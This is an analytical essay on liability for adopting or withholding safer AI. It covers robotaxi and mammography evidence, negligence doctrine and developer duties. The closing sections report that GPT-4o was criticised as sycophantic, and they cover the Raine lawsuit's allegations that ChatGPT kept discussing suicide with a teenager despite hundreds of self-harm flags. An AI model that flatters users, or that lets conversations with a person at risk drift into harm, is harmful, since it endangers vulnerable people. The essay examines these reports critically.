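Nobody assigns robotaxis to streets at random, so some doubt always remains about whether they and the human drivers faced the same risks. A randomised trial removes most of that doubt. One example is the Swedish MASAI trial, for which researchers recruited women in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read it unless the score was 10, in which case two did. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms.

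AI support probably raised the number of cancers found at screening by 9% to 51%, allowing for chance. The radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do.

But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily reduce harm. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, so finding them only leads to needless treatment. A better test is the number of interval cancers, the kind Ruth Dale had after her all-clear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in the *Lancet* that over two years there were 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The AI-supported group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 compared with 59.

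A reduction of 12% is encouraging, but the interval around it runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It was designed to test only whether AI support would be worse by more than 20%, and it showed that AI support would not be. For a clinic that screens 20,000 women, the 28 extra cancers found at screening would be accompanied by only about four fewer cancers appearing in the next two years. Radiologists would have found some of the other 24 at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. So a hospital that leaves the tool off probably harms fewer women than the figure of 28 suggests. The trial has also not yet shown any effect on deaths, and doing so would take many more years.

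AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced a tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% after they had got used to having it for other patients. The study wasn't randomised, so the doctors may have been busier or the patients different. If the tool did cause the drop, a fair assessment of it has to subtract what patients lose whenever it is switched off or breaks down. A hospital that later gives up the tool may also find that its doctors are worse than they were before they had it.

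### Careful drivers, new roads and shared faults

Waymo's human baseline includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA regards the average driver as far too low a bar, which is a reasonable complaint if a robotaxi would replace a careful driver. Waymo uses a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger when it tests its software, but says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

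The nearest available comparison is with people in newer cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers overall and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars, so the gap hardly narrowed. However, Waymo took part in the research, and a new car doesn't make its driver careful. To match Waymo's injury record, a group of careful drivers would need to have fewer than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes. Some drivers may be that safe, but it seems unlikely that all of a taxi firm's drivers would be.

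Which people to compare with depends on who is deciding. A taxi firm should use its own drivers' record, and a hospital its own radiologists', because those are the people the system would replace. A regulator deciding for a whole city should use the mixture of people who would really stop driving, which includes some who would otherwise have driven home drunk. It should also remember those who would have taken the bus. (More trips can cancel out a lower risk per trip, as they did with air strikes, but at Waymo's injury rate the cars would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced.)

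A good safety record in one setting can also mislead people about another. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets and, so far, cities with hardly any snow. The company began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, after years of testing there. By the following June, its cars had driven onto closed freeways in at least 13 incidents, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because the software could let them enter a closed construction zone and keep driving (NHTSA, 2026).

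On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, after three of them had entered a construction closure near San Francisco. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state objected to recurring incursions despite earlier corrections. Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere and issued another recall. It says that nobody was hurt in these incidents and nothing was hit, so they don't show that its cars are more dangerous on freeways than human drivers are. But the cars' record on city streets was never good grounds for inferring that they would be 82% safer on freeways, because handling closed lanes at 65 miles an hour is a different problem.

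Actuaries handle this situation with credibility weighting. They start from a cautious general estimate and move towards the new record only as relevant experience accumulates. The same caution makes sense with MASAI, which tested one AI system on one make of scanner, with fairly experienced Swedish radiologists. In a country where only one radiologist reads each scan, the tool might help more because the baseline is weaker, or less because there is no second radiologist to catch what the first and the software both miss.

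The most difficult failures to allow for are the ones that every copy of a system shares. If one taxi driver misunderstands a road sign, the others probably don't. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars after finding that they could enter closed lanes and could move off too early when a police officer was directing traffic. A single event can also affect many cars at once, as when Waymo's cars stopped at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco.

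This undermines the calculation of miles, which assumed that deaths happen independently. Suppose a fleet drives ten billion miles a year and ordinarily kills 27 people, while human drivers would kill 134 at the 2022 rate. The fleet then saves 107 lives a year. If a faulty update also kills 500 people in one morning every ten years, that adds an average of 50 deaths a year, and the fleet is still safer than human drivers. If it happens every four years, it adds 125, and the fleet is more dangerous.

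Hundreds of millions of uneventful miles would hardly help to tell these two fleets apart. The number of updates the company has made matters more, because each one could cause a disaster. By the same rule of 3, thirty updates without a disaster show only that the chance per update is below about 10%. If the company updates its cars every month, that is consistent with an average of more than one disaster a year.

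In practice there is other evidence, such as simulated emergencies and the company's care in trying each update on a few cars first. Shared software also allows a repair to reach every car within days, whereas nobody can retrain every human driver. The school buses show that such a repair may not work. But a director or regulator who hears about a possible shared failure should ask how large and how likely it is, and not disregard everything else just because the failure is possible.

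### How much evidence is enough

A duty to investigate an AI system requires less evidence than a duty to use it. A hospital director would be unreasonable not to investigate a tool once a large, credible study has found a clear benefit in work like hers, since her staff can try the tool on old scans without any risk to patients.

Leaving a system unused for safety reasons becomes unreasonable when a competent person, after allowing for likely faults in the evidence, would still clearly expect it to do less harm. She should have results from conditions like her own and a baseline that matches her own staff, preferably from someone who isn't selling the system. She should also know of no serious danger to a particular group that she couldn't guard against. She can test her conclusion by asking how wrong the evidence would have to be to change it. Waymo's estimate of human injury crashes would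 have to be more than five times too high, which is very hard to believe. MASAI is a closer case. The gain in cancers found is too large to be luck, but in 2025 a director could reasonably have wondered whether the extra cancers mattered. The interval-cancer results have since weakened that doubt, and a hospital whose own tests agree with the trial would now need a better reason than uncertainty to leave the tool off.

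None of this requires certainty. Researchers ask for 95% confidence to limit false discoveries, because in research overlooking a real benefit is usually the less serious mistake. Patients suffer from both mistakes, so a hospital has no reason to weigh them that way. Suppose the director thinks there is a 90% chance that the tool would find 28 more cancers a year and a 10% chance that it would miss ten that her radiologists now find. On average, using it would find about 24 more cancers a year. Her evidence falls short of the scientific standard, but if the cancers are equally serious and the false alarms few, the remaining doubt is a poor reason not to use the tool. If there were instead a 10% chance that an undetected fault would make it miss 500 cancers, she would have an excellent reason not to use it.

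People also cannot be certain about a system's rarest harms until it is in use. If every American city had demanded proof of fewer deaths before admitting driverless cars, no company could have driven the 224 million miles needed to provide it. Cities had to decide on weaker evidence, first from test tracks, simulations and cars with a person ready to take over, and later from injuries on a few streets. A city considering Waymo today has far better evidence than Phoenix had in 2020. It therefore has less excuse for ignoring the evidence about ordinary streets, though it can still reasonably keep the cars off its freeways.

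## When a user is negligent for not adopting AI

Long before AI, judges had to decide whether someone was at fault for not using a new safety device. The best-known case is about weather forecasts. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* headed north from Virginia, each towing three coal barges. Around midnight on the 8th they passed Delaware Breakwater, the only shelter on the way to New York, in good weather and with a steady barometer. The next day a gale caught them off New Jersey and two barges sank, though the crews got off safely.

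A naval radio station had forecast stronger winds on the 8th, and four other tugs on the same route had taken shelter at the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had heard the forecast. The captains of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* also had radios, but these were their personal sets, one of them home-made, and neither worked properly. When the owners of the lost coal sued, the tugs' owner replied that no statute required a tug to carry a radio. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, Judge Coxe still held the tugs' owner liable, though that owner shared the cost with the owner of the barges, which had been unfit for sea.

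Judge Learned Hand upheld the decision on appeal in 1932, in an opinion that Whitney abridges in *The T.J. Hooper*, a handout for an economics course. Judge Coxe had counted every radio on board, and one captain had told him that 90% of coastal tugs carried one. Hand counted only the radios that owners supplied, and found just one company that supplied them. He still thought the tugs' owner was at fault, because a suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection. He wrote that common practice in a trade is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that the courts have the last word.

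Hand found no custom that he had to overrule, because only some tugs had radios. American courts have still followed his broader statement, and outside medicine they have often required precautions that an industry resisted.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations already use AI agents without approval (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). An employer who relies on whatever tools staff bring is in much the same position as the tugs' owner, who relied on the captains' private radios.

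### Weighing the burden against the harm

Hand put his reasoning into algebra fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew did a poor job of checking the mooring lines of the *Anna C*, a barge full of flour in New York Harbor. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge and sank it. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the attendant who should have noticed the leak had been ashore for twenty-one hours. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

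He said that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand held that the barge's owner should have had someone on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. But he added that the attendant could not be required to stay aboard all the time, and he left open whether custom might determine if someone had to be there at night. He therefore did not expect the formula to decide everything. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, says that in English law the formula is an aid to analysis and not a legal test.

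For a new tool, P has to be the amount by which the tool lowers the probability of harm, because it won't prevent every injury. Suppose a clinic screens 20,000 women a year, and an AI tool would spare four of them a late diagnosis. If each late diagnosis does £150,000 of harm, P × L is 0.0002 × £150,000, or £30 per woman, which comes to £600,000 a year for the clinic. The software costs £4 a scan, and training and support cost £100,000 a year however many women it screens. The burden is £180,000 a year, which is less than the £600,000 of harm avoided, so leaving the tool off is negligent.

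That calculation leaves out false alarms. Suppose the tool leads the clinic to call back 200 more healthy women a year, and each false alarm costs £1,000 in further tests, radiologists' time, worry and the occasional needless biopsy. The burden rises to £380,000, which is still less than £600,000. It reaches £600,000, and the answer changes, at 420 extra false alarms a year, about one for every 48 women screened.

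| Invented clinic | Yearly burden | Yearly harm avoided | Negligent to leave the tool off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra false alarms | £180,000 | £600,000 | Yes |
| 200 extra false alarms | £380,000 | £600,000 | Yes |
| 500 extra false alarms | £680,000 | £600,000 | No |
| 200 false alarms, and the tool helps two women instead of four | £380,000 | £300,000 | No |
| The same, but the tool saves £150,000 of radiologists' time | £230,000 | £300,000 | Yes |
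| 2,000 women a year, with 20 extra false alarms | £128,000 | £60,000 | No |

The last row shows that a small clinic may reasonably do without a tool that a large one must use. The threshold with these numbers is 6,250 women a year. Staff time can count for or against adopting a tool, since radiologists spend hours on a tool that needs checking but save hours with one that replaces a second reading.

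False alarms matter so much because most people screened are healthy. In Berz's example, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 90% of cancers but also flags 9% of healthy women. Among 10,000 women, it flags 90 who have cancer and 891 who do not, so a woman who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. A doctor who mistakes the test's 90% detection rate for her chance of having cancer will badly overrate the test. The Hand formula should include only the false alarms that the tool adds to those radiologists already raise, and MASAI found no significant increase.

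Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* argues that the formula does not work for some medical AI. If a hospital uses a tool because it detects patterns that no human can see, a doctor cannot check its findings, and the burden of checking becomes practically infinite. This is a serious problem for a rule that doctors must verify every output, but it gives a hospital little excuse for not using the tool. The hospital can find out how often the tool is right by testing it on old scans with known outcomes, without understanding any individual result.

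Berz raises a similar doubt, that nobody can work out the risk to an individual patient from a system whose reasoning is hidden. That matters to a doctor deciding whether to trust a particular flag, but a director deciding whether to use the tool for 20,000 women needs to know the average risk and whatever is known about groups for whom it works badly.

### Why doctors are judged by other doctors

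Medicine was long an exception to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. In most American states a patient had to show that the doctor had departed from the customary practice of other doctors, often those in the same area. Such claims were hard to win because few doctors would testify against a colleague. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau describe in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* how this protection has weakened. By 2009 almost half the states judged doctors by what a reasonable doctor would do instead of by custom, and most courts now compare specialists with others in their field nationally.

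Even where custom counted, it could change quickly. In 1910 a Washington state court heard that doctors took X-rays only as a matter of extreme care, and it declined to treat a missing X-ray as conclusive proof of negligence. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to make out a case. Courts can also move too fast. Early studies suggested that electronically monitoring a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths, brain damage and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those hopes, but verdicts against doctors continued, and American hospitals still use the monitors in about 85% of births.

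The most disputed case is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). A woman in her early thirties had lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her eye doctors could have detected earlier with a simple pressure test. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. Washington's Supreme Court held the doctors negligent, citing *The T.J. Hooper* and the low cost of the test. Critics attacked the decision, and no other court followed it directly. Although each test costs little, doctors would have to give about 25,000 of them to find one case, and each can raise a false alarm. The judges may still have been right, but they needed something like the table above to show it.

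English law gives more weight to professional opinion. In *Bolam* (1957) a patient was injured during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctors gave him no relaxant drug and did not hold him down. He lost because a responsible body of doctors worked the same way. In *Bolitho* (1997) the court added that the doctors' opinion must have a logical basis, which includes weighing the risks against the benefits. In *Marriott* (1999) a GP had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital for tests. The court rejected the defence because the possible harm was so serious that even a small chance of it made the GP's decision illogical.

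If Ruth Dale's family sued, the hospital could call radiologists from other clinics to say that they too read scans without AI. But the hospital had already installed the software, and its own test had shown that the tool could find cancers its radiologists were missing. Under *Bolitho*, the judge could reject the experts' opinion if they could not explain why a clinic in that position would leave the tool off. A hospital that had never bought or tested the tool would be safer in court. It is also debatable whether *Bolam* should protect the decision to leave the tool off at all if a finance committee made it.

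In a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen explained that when the standard of care is based on custom, a doctor who gives the usual treatment is generally safe from liability, even if an AI system correctly recommended something else. A doctor who departs from the usual treatment on an AI's advice may be liable if the patient is harmed. The legally safest course for doctors is therefore to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of its value. Price, Gerke and Cohen expected this to change if using AI became part of standard care.

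### When the law pushes doctors aside

Froomkin and colleagues consider what happens after that change. They argue that once machines are demonstrably better at a kind of diagnosis, malpractice law will require their use. The requirement will come first in states that judge doctors by what a reasonable doctor would do, and later, once use is common, in states that still defer to custom. They expect this to happen faster than with earlier technology, because a hospital can send its scans to a computer anywhere without buying a new machine or teaching surgeons a new operation. If they are right, the small clinic in the last row of the table will soon lose its excuse.

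At first the standard of care would probably be a doctor and a machine together, since they make different mistakes. But the hospital has to pay for both. Once the machine alone does as well as the two together, insurers will want fewer doctors, and each remaining doctor will have to review more cases until they can do little more than glance at each one. Doctors who overrule the machine will also take a large legal risk, because if they are wrong, the patient's lawyer can point to the machine's better record.

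Froomkin and colleagues think this could eventually make care worse. With fewer radiologists employed, fewer people will train as radiologists, and developers will have fewer experts to label data for new systems. If machines also make nearly all the diagnoses and choose the treatments, the records will consist largely of the machines' own decisions. If a machine then consistently misread some set of symptoms, there would be no cases in which a doctor tried something else and the patient recovered, so the mistake could go unnoticed. The drop in detection among Polish doctors who had got used to AI in colonoscopy is early evidence that human expertise could decline, but not for the predicted effects on data and error detection.

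Negligence law is poorly suited to preventing this loss of skill, because a court looks at one patient and one hospital. Each hospital that relies on the machine may be giving its own patients the best care available, even if together the hospitals are leaving doctors without the skills that later patients will need. Froomkin and colleagues would change the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a doctor. They admit that this would be expensive, and more patients might die if doctors often overruled a better machine. Paying some radiologists to keep reading scans unaided, as training and as a check on the software, would address the problem more directly.

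### Errors that users cannot foresee

When a hospital adopts AI, the AI's mistakes will still harm some patients. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) argues that these patients will often receive no compensation. Negligence requires that the user could have foreseen the harm and avoided it by taking more care. But many AI tools are useful because they find patterns people cannot recognise, so the user often can't tell a correct result from a mistaken one. Injuries may fall overall, but the people who are still injured lose the ability to show that anyone was at fault.

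Blycha and colleagues, who write about AI agents, would answer that the law requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. If everyone knows that agents sometimes act unpredictably, that unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. This seems right about foreseeability, since a hospital knows that any mammogram tool will miss some cancers. But Selbst's argument also depends on whether the user could have avoided the harm. If adopting the tool was sensible and no reasonable check would have caught the error, the hospital was not negligent.

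A radiologist who misses a cancer that a competent colleague would have seen is negligent, but a hospital may not be at fault if a well-tested tool misses the same cancer. This gives hospitals a reason to adopt AI that has little to do with safety. But Selbst's argument doesn't help a hospital that leaves the tool off. Its director can see that the tool would prevent harm if she knows that it makes fewer mistakes than her staff do, even if she can't predict which mistakes it will make.

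### Whether leaving AI unused is already a breach

Like Lavy and colleagues, Berz accepts that a doctor can in principle be negligent for not using AI, but she sets demanding conditions. A regulator must have approved the tool, because using an unapproved device is itself strong evidence of negligence. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on treatments, must have endorsed it. The developer must have disclosed enough about the tool's purpose, data and limits for a doctor to judge when to rely on it.

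Once those conditions hold, Berz would expect a doctor to use the tool or explain why not. Good reasons would be that the tool was unavailable, that the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or that the patient had refused, but unease alone would not be enough. Berz thinks a good average record is not enough by itself, partly because a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in question. Adoption also takes more work than it appears to, as the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI, 20 of them legally required.

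The endorsement condition saves doctors from having to evaluate software themselves, and it would have spared them some of the trouble over fetal monitors. But an endorsing body can lag as badly as any trade. NICE already issues guidance on AI, including software that helps doctors assess strokes, but it cannot evaluate every tool promptly. If a hospital's own careful tests show a large benefit, it seems wrong to let the hospital ignore them until NICE reports. Endorsement makes more sense as a condition for blaming an individual doctor than for blaming the institution that ran the tests.

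For now, these are arguments about how judges should extend old principles. Berz relies on cases about older medicine and cites none in which a court held a doctor liable for not using AI. She also says that doctors have no general duty to follow an AI system's recommendations.

Lawsuits over the use of software suggest how a court might reason. In the 1990s and 2000s, American insurers used a program called Colossus to value injury claims. They described it as advisory, but it put heavy pressure on the staff who settled claims. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026) explains that courts treated the program as part of how the insurer chose to act. By the same reasoning, a hospital that installs a mammogram tool but gives radiologists no time to look at its flags has chosen that arrangement and can't shift the blame to the radiologist on duty.

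### What an injured person still has to prove

The Hand formula applies only to someone who already owes a duty of care. The laboratory across the road from Ruth Dale's hospital had no duty to rescue her, so a court would not apply the formula to it. This is rarely an obstacle for patients who sue their own hospital. Berz says that once a doctor is treating someone, leaving out a diagnostic tool is a question about the quality of the care and falls outside the special rules on omissions.

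Proving that the tool would have prevented the injury is usually harder. The cargo owners in *The T.J. Hooper* had unusually good evidence. Four similar tugs had taken shelter that evening. The captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he "certainly" would have done so if he had heard the forecast, and the captain of the *Hooper* said "quite likely". In an AI case, the claimant has to reconstruct what the software would have found. Froomkin and colleagues point out that this may require an exact copy of the system and its data as they were at the time.

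Even a good reconstruction may not be enough to prove causation. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the tool would have flagged Ruth Dale's scan, an 80% chance that a radiologist would then have called her back, and a 60% chance that earlier treatment would have saved her. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 38%, and her family needs more than 50%. Someone ran the tool on her scan and it marked the cancer, which removes the first doubt but only raises the figure to 48%. A judge who decides the three questions one at a time, as judges often do, would find for the family on each of them. If ignoring the flag would itself have been negligent, the hospital also can't avoid liability by saying that its radiologist would have ignored it.

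Missing records sometimes help the claimant. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had not taken the noise measurements that the law required, so the court judged the claimant's evidence more favourably. A court might do the same if a hospital had wrongly deleted Ruth Dale's scan, but the hospital had no duty to record what a tool it didn't use would have found.

A patient who has no scan to run through the tool would have to rely on statistics, which are rarely strong enough to prove her case. With the reduction found in MASAI, a clinic that screens 20,000 women would have 31 cancers between screening rounds instead of 35. If the clinic doesn't use the tool, each of the 35 women can show only about a 12% chance that it would have made a difference to her. For a patient to win on statistics alone, the tool would have to reduce these cancers by more than half. The clinic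 may therefore fail four women in each round of screening without being liable to any of them.

The lost-chance doctrine would change this by letting patients claim for the loss of a chance of a better outcome. English law rejects it for medical injuries. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. He lost by three judges to two because he would probably have died early even with prompt treatment. Some American states accept the doctrine. In *Herskovits v Group Health* (1983), the court that had decided *Helling* allowed a claim over a fall in the chance of survival from 39% to 25%, and courts elsewhere have since awarded damages in proportion to the chance lost.

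Proportional damages would suit cases of unused AI especially well. If each of the 35 women could recover four thirty-fifths of the £150,000, she would receive about £17,000, and the clinic would pay a total of £600,000. In the invented example, that equals the harm the clinic causes by leaving the tool off, so the clinic would save money by using the tool whenever the Hand formula requires it. However, judges have accepted lost-chance claims mostly from patients with medical evidence about their own case, and they might refuse a claim based only on a trial's average.

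### Duties to do what is reasonably practicable

Workplace safety law avoids some of these obstacles. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect their staff, and anyone else their work puts at risk, so far as is "reasonably practicable". Under *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This is stricter than the Hand formula. Suppose a warehouse could spend £12,000 a year on an AI camera that stops a forklift truck when someone walks behind it, preventing £8,000 worth of expected injury. The warehouse would not be negligent under the Hand formula if it went without the camera, but £12,000 is hardly grossly disproportionate to £8,000, so the Act may well require it.

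Using an effective, affordable tool can therefore become an obligation without any court or professional body announcing a new standard. Inspectors can act before anyone is hurt. If a case comes to trial, prosecutors need only show that people were exposed to a risk, and the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Employers can still argue that the tool would not work in their warehouse, or that drivers would stop looking behind them once they had it. The second argument is worth taking seriously because, in a 2016 experiment that Htin describes, everyone in a simulated fire followed a robot guide towards a blocked exit, even though it had malfunctioned earlier and another exit was clearly marked.

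Breaking the Act's general duties does not by itself entitle an injured worker to damages. A worker hit by a forklift must still sue in negligence and prove that the camera would have stopped the truck. That should be easier than proving what software would have detected in a mammogram, because an engineer can fit the camera to the same truck and test it by reversing towards a dummy.

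## What developers owe when they hold a safer system back

A warehouse can install an AI camera, or a hospital an AI tool, only if a developer has released it. Developers tend to know before anyone else which of their systems is safer. They can hold a safer system back by continuing to sell a less safe model, by building a safeguard but leaving it out of the product, or by not releasing an entirely new and useful system.

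A developer that sells the worse model or leaves out the safeguard resembles the taxi firm whose human drivers kill four pedestrians a year. It profits from an activity that can hurt people, and it has a way to make that activity less harmful. A developer that keeps a new system to itself is more like the laboratory across the road from Ruth Dale's hospital, which had done nothing to her. (A company that shelves a model because it failed safety tests is in neither position, since what it holds back isn't safer.)

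### Reasonable alternative designs

American product law has a test for omitted precautions of this kind. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many state courts follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. The alternative must have been feasible at the time of sale, but it need not have been on the market. Courts weigh the harm it would have prevented against its extra cost and any loss of usefulness, so a motorcycle isn't defective just because cars are safer.

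Suppose a company runs an old chatbot and a new one. Each month 100,000 people in serious distress talk to the old one, which gives 400 of them a dangerous reply. The new one would give 200. If one dangerous reply in a hundred leads to an injury costing $1 million, replacing the old chatbot would prevent two injuries a month, or $2 million of harm. But 300,000 subscribers prefer the old one and would each pay $5 a month to keep it, so replacing it costs them $1.5 million a month. If those are the only choices, the company should replace it.

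Now suppose the company could keep the old chatbot but pass conversations with distressed people to the new one, at a cost of $100,000 a month. If this prevents 90% of the injuries, it avoids $1.8 million of harm. Removing the old chatbot altogether would cost another $1.4 million and avoid only $200,000 more harm. The company would be at fault for running the old chatbot without this safeguard, but not for keeping it with the safeguard in place.

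It is uncertain how far product law covers chatbots. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. However, an injured person can also sue for negligence, and Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that most product law now depends on reasonableness too. He thinks a reasonable developer must know commonly used techniques but need not adopt cutting-edge research. That limit gives little protection to a company that has already built and tested the safeguard itself.

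A seller's duties can continue after the sale. The *Restatement* requires a warning if the seller learns of a substantial risk, can reach the people affected, and the danger is great enough to justify the effort of warning them. It seldom requires a recall unless a government has ordered one. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that negligence law can go further. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company's duty can range from giving a warning, to strengthening it, to taking the drug off the market. The company must withdraw the drug when it knows or should know that nobody ought to use it, which is much harder to prove than the existence of a safer drug.

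Judges developed these rules for goods that leave the factory. Most chatbots run on the company's own computers, so the company supplies the product again with every reply and can quickly replace it for everyone. Having already sold the product is therefore a poor excuse for not replacing it. The excuse is better when people have downloaded a model and run it themselves, because nobody can recall those copies.

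### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users complained, and by the following week GPT-4o was again a default option for all paying customers, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Critics had called one version of GPT-4o nearly sycophantic (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI (2026) says some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative writing to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

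There is good evidence that a later version of GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rated both models' replies. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in conversations about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer where users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and 39% fewer where they showed signs of conditions such as psychosis. OpenAI chose conversations that are hard for models, so these figures don't show how often either model fails in ordinary use.

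They also don't show that OpenAI had a safer model in August. In its automated tests on self-harm, the August version of GPT-5 fell short in 23% of conversations and the October version in 9%, a drop of about 61%. If clinicians had seen the same drop, they would have found more undesired replies from the August version than from GPT-4o. The automated tests and the clinicians' ratings aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't establish how the August version would have done with clinicians. It is still a reason not to blame OpenAI for bringing GPT-4o back just because GPT-5 was newer.

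By late October OpenAI knew it had a safer model, but it kept GPT-4o on sale until February. Its best defence is that it had begun to do what the company in the invented example should do. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announcing in September that OpenAI was testing a system that could move sensitive messages to a model better able to handle them. A novelist could keep using GPT-4o, while someone in distress would get the other model. Keeping GPT-4o was defensible if the system caught most of these messages, but if it missed many, the novelist's convenience was a weak reason to leave other users at risk.

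OpenAI also had reasons not to remove GPT-4o abruptly. Someone who relied on it emotionally might have taken its loss badly, or moved to another company's chatbot with weaker safeguards. Those are reasons to give notice, though, and they carry little weight once users have had time to adjust. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised plenty of notice, but the company gave fifteen days.

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it said that newer models now had the personality users had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not give safety as a reason. Low use limits the total harm, but it also means few people lose anything by the withdrawal, and those who had stayed may have been the most attached. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that other companies could still build products on GPT-4o. This matters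 little if the product sorts invoices, but a companion app for lonely people would need its own safeguards.

### Safeguards that stay switched off

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI could stop conversations automatically, and did so when people asked for copyrighted song lyrics, but chose not to when people talked about suicide. They also allege that its software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that these flags never led to an intervention.

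The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse conversations about suicide, and told the model to continue them and encourage people to seek help. As quoted in the complaint, the old rule covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, rather than every conversation about suicide, so the change may have been smaller than the family says.

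OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

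If the allegation about song lyrics is true, OpenAI was able to end the conversations. But ending them wouldn't necessarily have been safer, since a person in despair might then have had nobody to talk to. It might have been better to keep talking, refuse any information that could help him hurt himself, and bring in a parent or a counsellor.

False alarms also limit what a company should do automatically. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. Suppose its software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would flag 450 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. A rule that ended the conversation at every flag would therefore mostly cut off people who were in no danger. Hundreds of flags on one teenager's account are much stronger evidence than a single flag, and would justify a stronger response.

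Such safeguards seem to impose only a modest burden. When OpenAI later tested one that helps ChatGPT recognise risk building up over time, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without it in everyday chats. The company has since added alerts for parents and a Trusted Contact feature. These additions make it hard to argue that such safeguards would have ruined the product, though they don't prove that OpenAI could have had them ready by April 2025.

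Privacy is a more serious consideration. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* gives it as the reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. People might stop confiding in a chatbot that could send police to their home. But privacy is no reason to give a suicidal person dangerous information, and it is a weaker objection to alerting someone the user has chosen.

The family must also show that the lack of the safeguard caused the death, which would be difficult for Ruth Dale's family. American courts sometimes make this easier. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

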